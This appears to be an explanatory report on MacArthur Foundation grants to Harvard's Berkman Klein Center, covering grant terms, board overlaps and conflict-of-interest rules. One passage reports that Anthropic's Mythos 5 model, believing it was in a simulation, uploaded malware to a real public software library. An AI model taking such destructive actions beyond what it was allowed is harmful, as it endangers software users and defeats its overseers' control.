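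The 2023 grant of $2,650,000 has no such limits. The MacArthur Foundation describes it as flexible support for the center, and lists five areas in which the center works:

- projects that connect Harvard faculty who study new technologies
- policy discussions among people from different sectors
- the Cyberlaw Clinic, which gives free legal help on technology
- the fellowship program
- "pop-ups", which are temporary initiatives on particular problems

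AI research could fit into any of these. The clinic, for example, had already worked on AI principles in 2019.

The grant's term is less clear. In April 2026 the MacArthur Foundation's database listed it as three years, an average of about $883,000 a year. By August the foundation had changed the term to five years without changing the amount, which lowered the average to $530,000 a year. The three-year term matches the December 2026 end date that the center had given.

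MacArthur may have given the center more time to spend the same money, as foundations often do. But if it added $2 million to a smaller award, as its tax returns suggest, it may have updated the amount in the database before it updated the term. In that case, the support began at about $217,000 a year and later grew much larger. The database listed no newer grant in August 2026, so the two extra years do not come from a separate award.

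Even the higher average is less than a third of the $2.8 million a year that the center received from the AI Fund between 2017 and 2019. But few of the center's funders give it unrestricted money. In December 2024 the center named 11 current funders, and only three of them supported it as a whole: MacArthur, Michael Klein and the Stella P. Holt Foundation. Most of the others paid for particular programs. Two of the AI Fund's donors were still on the list. Reid Hoffman funded digital teaching and research on social media, and the Knight Foundation funded a fellowship on technology governance.

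None of the 11 entries mentions AI, although the center was already working on it. In July 2023, the center and Harvard Law School had announced a joint initiative to study how AI affects the legal system (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). Some of the center's AI work at this time therefore probably depended on general funds, possibly including MacArthur's, though the law school may also have paid for part of it.

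### The center's AI work in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, the center was seeking fellows whose research projects fit its "interdisciplinary AI research agenda", according to Islamic Law Blog's *Call for Applications* for fellowships starting in 2026. MacArthur's description of the 2023 grant includes the fellowship program as one of five areas. Together, these sources are the best evidence that the grant could support AI research, though they do not show which funder paid for any particular fellow.

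The center also holds public events on AI, including a September 2026 panel on AI "constitutions", documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. The main guest was Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, a think tank inside the AI company Anthropic. Zittrain, the center's director, moderated. He and another panelist, the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, had been among more than a dozen outside reviewers of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models.

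*One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026) reports that Kingsland admitted Claude did not always follow its constitution. In one case that Anthropic had reported that summer, its Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, where the malware stayed for less than an hour. The panel addressed whether a company's written rules reliably control its models, which is a problem in AI governance.

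A third example is the research initiative on AI and the safety of young people that the center started in July 2026 with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Teams led by Harvard faculty will study how AI affects children and teenagers, and the center wants to improve the tests used to judge whether AI products are safe for them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026), the money comes from the Common Sense Media Catalyst Fund for AI & Youth Safety, a new fund at the center.

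The initiative builds on the center's earlier research on young people and digital media, a subject MacArthur helped to fund in 2009 and 2011. The fund's name identifies who pays for the new work, but flexible support can't be matched to particular work so easily. If MacArthur's grant pays the salary of an event manager who organizes a panel on AI one week and a talk on social media the next, the grant has supported AI work, but working out how much would require the manager's timesheets.

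A grant can also support work that none of its dollars pay for. If MacArthur's money covers office costs that Klein's gift would otherwise have paid for, the center can spend that gift on an AI fellow. The accounts would then show Klein as the fellow's funder, even if the center could not have afforded the fellow without MacArthur. To measure MacArthur's contribution properly, you would have to know what the center would have cut without the grant, and its accounts could not show that.

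Even a full budget by program might not show what the Berkman Klein Center spends on AI, because several of its activities involve the subject. In November 2026 the center's homepage featured four programs, none with AI in its name: professional learning, the Applied Social Media Lab, the fellowships and the Institute for Rebooting Social Media. The same page linked to articles on AI data centers and an intrusion involving OpenAI, written by people connected with the center.

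### John Palfrey and Martha Minow

Palfrey was the center's executive director from 2002 to 2008 and became MacArthur's president on September 1, 2019. He had been a MacArthur grantee long before he worked there. His CV, on a Harvard Law School website, lists more than $4 million in grants from MacArthur and other funders for research on internet filtering. When he was appointed president, he said the center's staff had come to know the foundation partly through receiving its grants (Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

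After stepping down as executive director, Palfrey stayed on the center's board of directors, which makes its main decisions about money, research and staff. He was still a director in December 2018, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2018). The MacArthur Foundation's *John Palfrey*, a 2019 profile introducing him as the incoming president, also lists the seat as current. A later MacArthur profile lists it as past, so he left the board sometime after the 2019 profile. In 2019 he also chaired the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the AI Fund's donors.

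Harvard Law School's *John Palfrey* lists Palfrey as a visiting professor of law for winter 2026, when he was also president of MacArthur.

Martha Minow's roles at Harvard and MacArthur overlapped for longer. She was dean of Harvard Law School from 2009 to 2017 and joined MacArthur's board in 2012. In December 2018 she became a director of the center, which credited her with supporting the early development of the Network of Centers and its work on young people. She chaired MacArthur's board from June 2022, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Martha Minow Elected to Chair MacArthur Board* (2022) describes her as still a director of the center. *Juan Salgado Elected to Chair MacArthur Board* (2025) announced that Salgado would succeed her in June 2025.

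When MacArthur approved the 2023 grant, its president was a former head of the center, and its board chair was either still one of the center's directors or had been until very recently. These overlapping roles alone do not show that either person influenced the grant.

The timing of the grants fits more than one explanation. The four-year gap ended in Palfrey's first full year as president, which could suggest that his arrival made a difference. But the 2020 grant also responded to the pandemic, which would have been a reason to fund the center under any president. MacArthur evidently valued the center before Palfrey or Minow had a senior role at the foundation, since it awarded the center $9,260,000 between 2003 and 2007, when Palfrey worked for the center and had no say over the foundation's money. The gap also occurred while Minow was on the board, where she had served since 2012.

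### MacArthur's rules on conflicts of interest

Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest* rules, directors and staff have a conflict if they are board members, officers or employees of an organization that would receive a grant. A research center within a university counts as an organization, and so does the university. Minow was a Harvard professor, so she would have had a conflict over a grant to the center even if she had not been one of its directors.

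Under its rules, MacArthur may not fund an organization whose chief executive is one of MacArthur's own directors or staff if the grant would exceed 5% of the organization's revenue. This rule would not have barred the 2020 or 2023 grant, because neither Palfrey nor Minow was running the center at the time.

In other cases MacArthur can still make the grant, in the following way:

1. Directors and staff disclose their outside connections every year, including any from the previous three years.
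2. Before a decision on a grant, the people making it learn of any conflict that a colleague has disclosed.
3. Anyone with a conflict stays out of the vote and the discussion. A director may still answer a question from another director or the president.
4. If a director or the president has the conflict, other people without one decide whether the grant is in the foundation's best interests.
5. The foundation keeps a record of what it did, and its general counsel reports each year to the board's audit committee.

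If the same rules applied in 2020, Palfrey had to disclose his seat on the center's board, because he had held it within the previous three years. He may also have had to stay out of the decision, but that depends on whether he was still on the board, because the definition of a conflict covers current positions.

The 2023 grant raises a different problem because MacArthur's rules don't specify a substitute for a board chair who has a conflict. The chair, in consultation with the president and the general counsel, decides whether a person with a conflict must leave the room during the discussion. In 2023 the chair was Minow and the president was Palfrey, so the general counsel's advice would have mattered more than usual.

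It is also unclear whether the board itself approved the two grants. If the staff approved the 2020 grant of $250,000 within a program budget, Minow may never have had to consider it.

MacArthur's database does not show whether Palfrey or Minow took part in either decision. Its entries give only a grant's amount, term and purpose, so they would not mention a recusal even if there had been one. The record that goes to the audit committee would show whether either of them took part.

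### MacArthur's own AI grants

Eric Sears, whom the AI Fund's evaluators had interviewed, directs MacArthur's main program on AI, Technology in the Public Interest. He and his colleague Leah Castleberry write that MacArthur has funded work on the social effects of AI for "the better part of a decade", and that the program adopted its first strategy for supporting the field in 2020. MacArthur was therefore probably funding AI work elsewhere during at least part of the period when it made no new grants to the center.

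The program now has a five-year strategy to strengthen democratic oversight of AI. Much of it concerns evaluations, which test how well and how safely a system performs, and audits, which usually check a system against a set standard or law. Sears and Castleberry argue that AI companies must take part in this work but should not run it alone because of their incentives. The program funds research on these methods, work on AI laws and regulations, and networks of people who use AI in fields such as health care and education. It is also exploring AI's role in national security and how well AI serves different languages.

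The center would fit this strategy quite well. Its new initiative on young people is largely about better ways to evaluate AI, and the center has long brought together researchers and officials. The program also prefers to give general operating support, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*, and MacArthur's 2023 grant to the center is of that kind. The database entry for the grant does not list the program that made it. If it was Technology in the Public Interest, the foundation may have seen the grant as support for AI governance from the start, even though the description does not mention AI.

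MacArthur's named AI grants have gone to other organizations. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and society. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million of its own grants to support the coalition's aims:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---:|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |
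| Brookings Institution | $2,000,000 | Advice for policymakers on benefits and risks |
| London School of Economics | $2,000,000 | Global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1,000,000 | International dialogue on AI and geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1,000,000 | Journalism on the effects of AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1,000,000 | Measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers |
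| Data & Society Research Institute | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public debate |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |
| **Total** | **$10,000,000** | |

These eight grants account for the full $10 million, so the center could not have received an unnamed share. The total is more than three times what MacArthur has given the center since 2020. The London School of Economics received $2 million, so MacArthur was willing to fund a university. MacArthur may have passed over the center because it already had a flexible grant, but the foundation gave no reason.

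Humanity AI also makes grants from a pooled fund. In May 2026 it awarded $8 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, including AI Now and the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded group that Ochigame had criticized. The other $3 million was for AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. The Berkman Klein Center was not among the recipients.

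The closest connection to the center is through the Digital Public Library of America, an AI Civics partner that will help bring the project to libraries around the country. Palfrey was the library's founding board chair and led the center's part in its development while he was a Harvard professor, according to a Berkman Center announcement. This connection is historical, and the $3 million is not a grant to the center.

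Palfrey has continued to promote work by people he knows from the center. In September 2026, the leaders of three large AI companies appeared to agree that development should slow down. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) welcomed this but doubted that much would change. He supported outside checks on AI companies and international cooperation, and wrote that the public should hear from more people than the companies' leaders. He recommended a lecture by Minow, a book co-written by the center's former executive director Urs Gasser, and the work of TechEquity, one of the groups that had received $500,000 from Humanity AI in May. He said MacArthur would keep funding such people and groups, but announced no new grant to the center.

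Humanity AI planned another $10 million in grants through an open call in the summer of 2026. Organizations would be able to apply, whereas Technology in the Public Interest does not accept unsolicited proposals.
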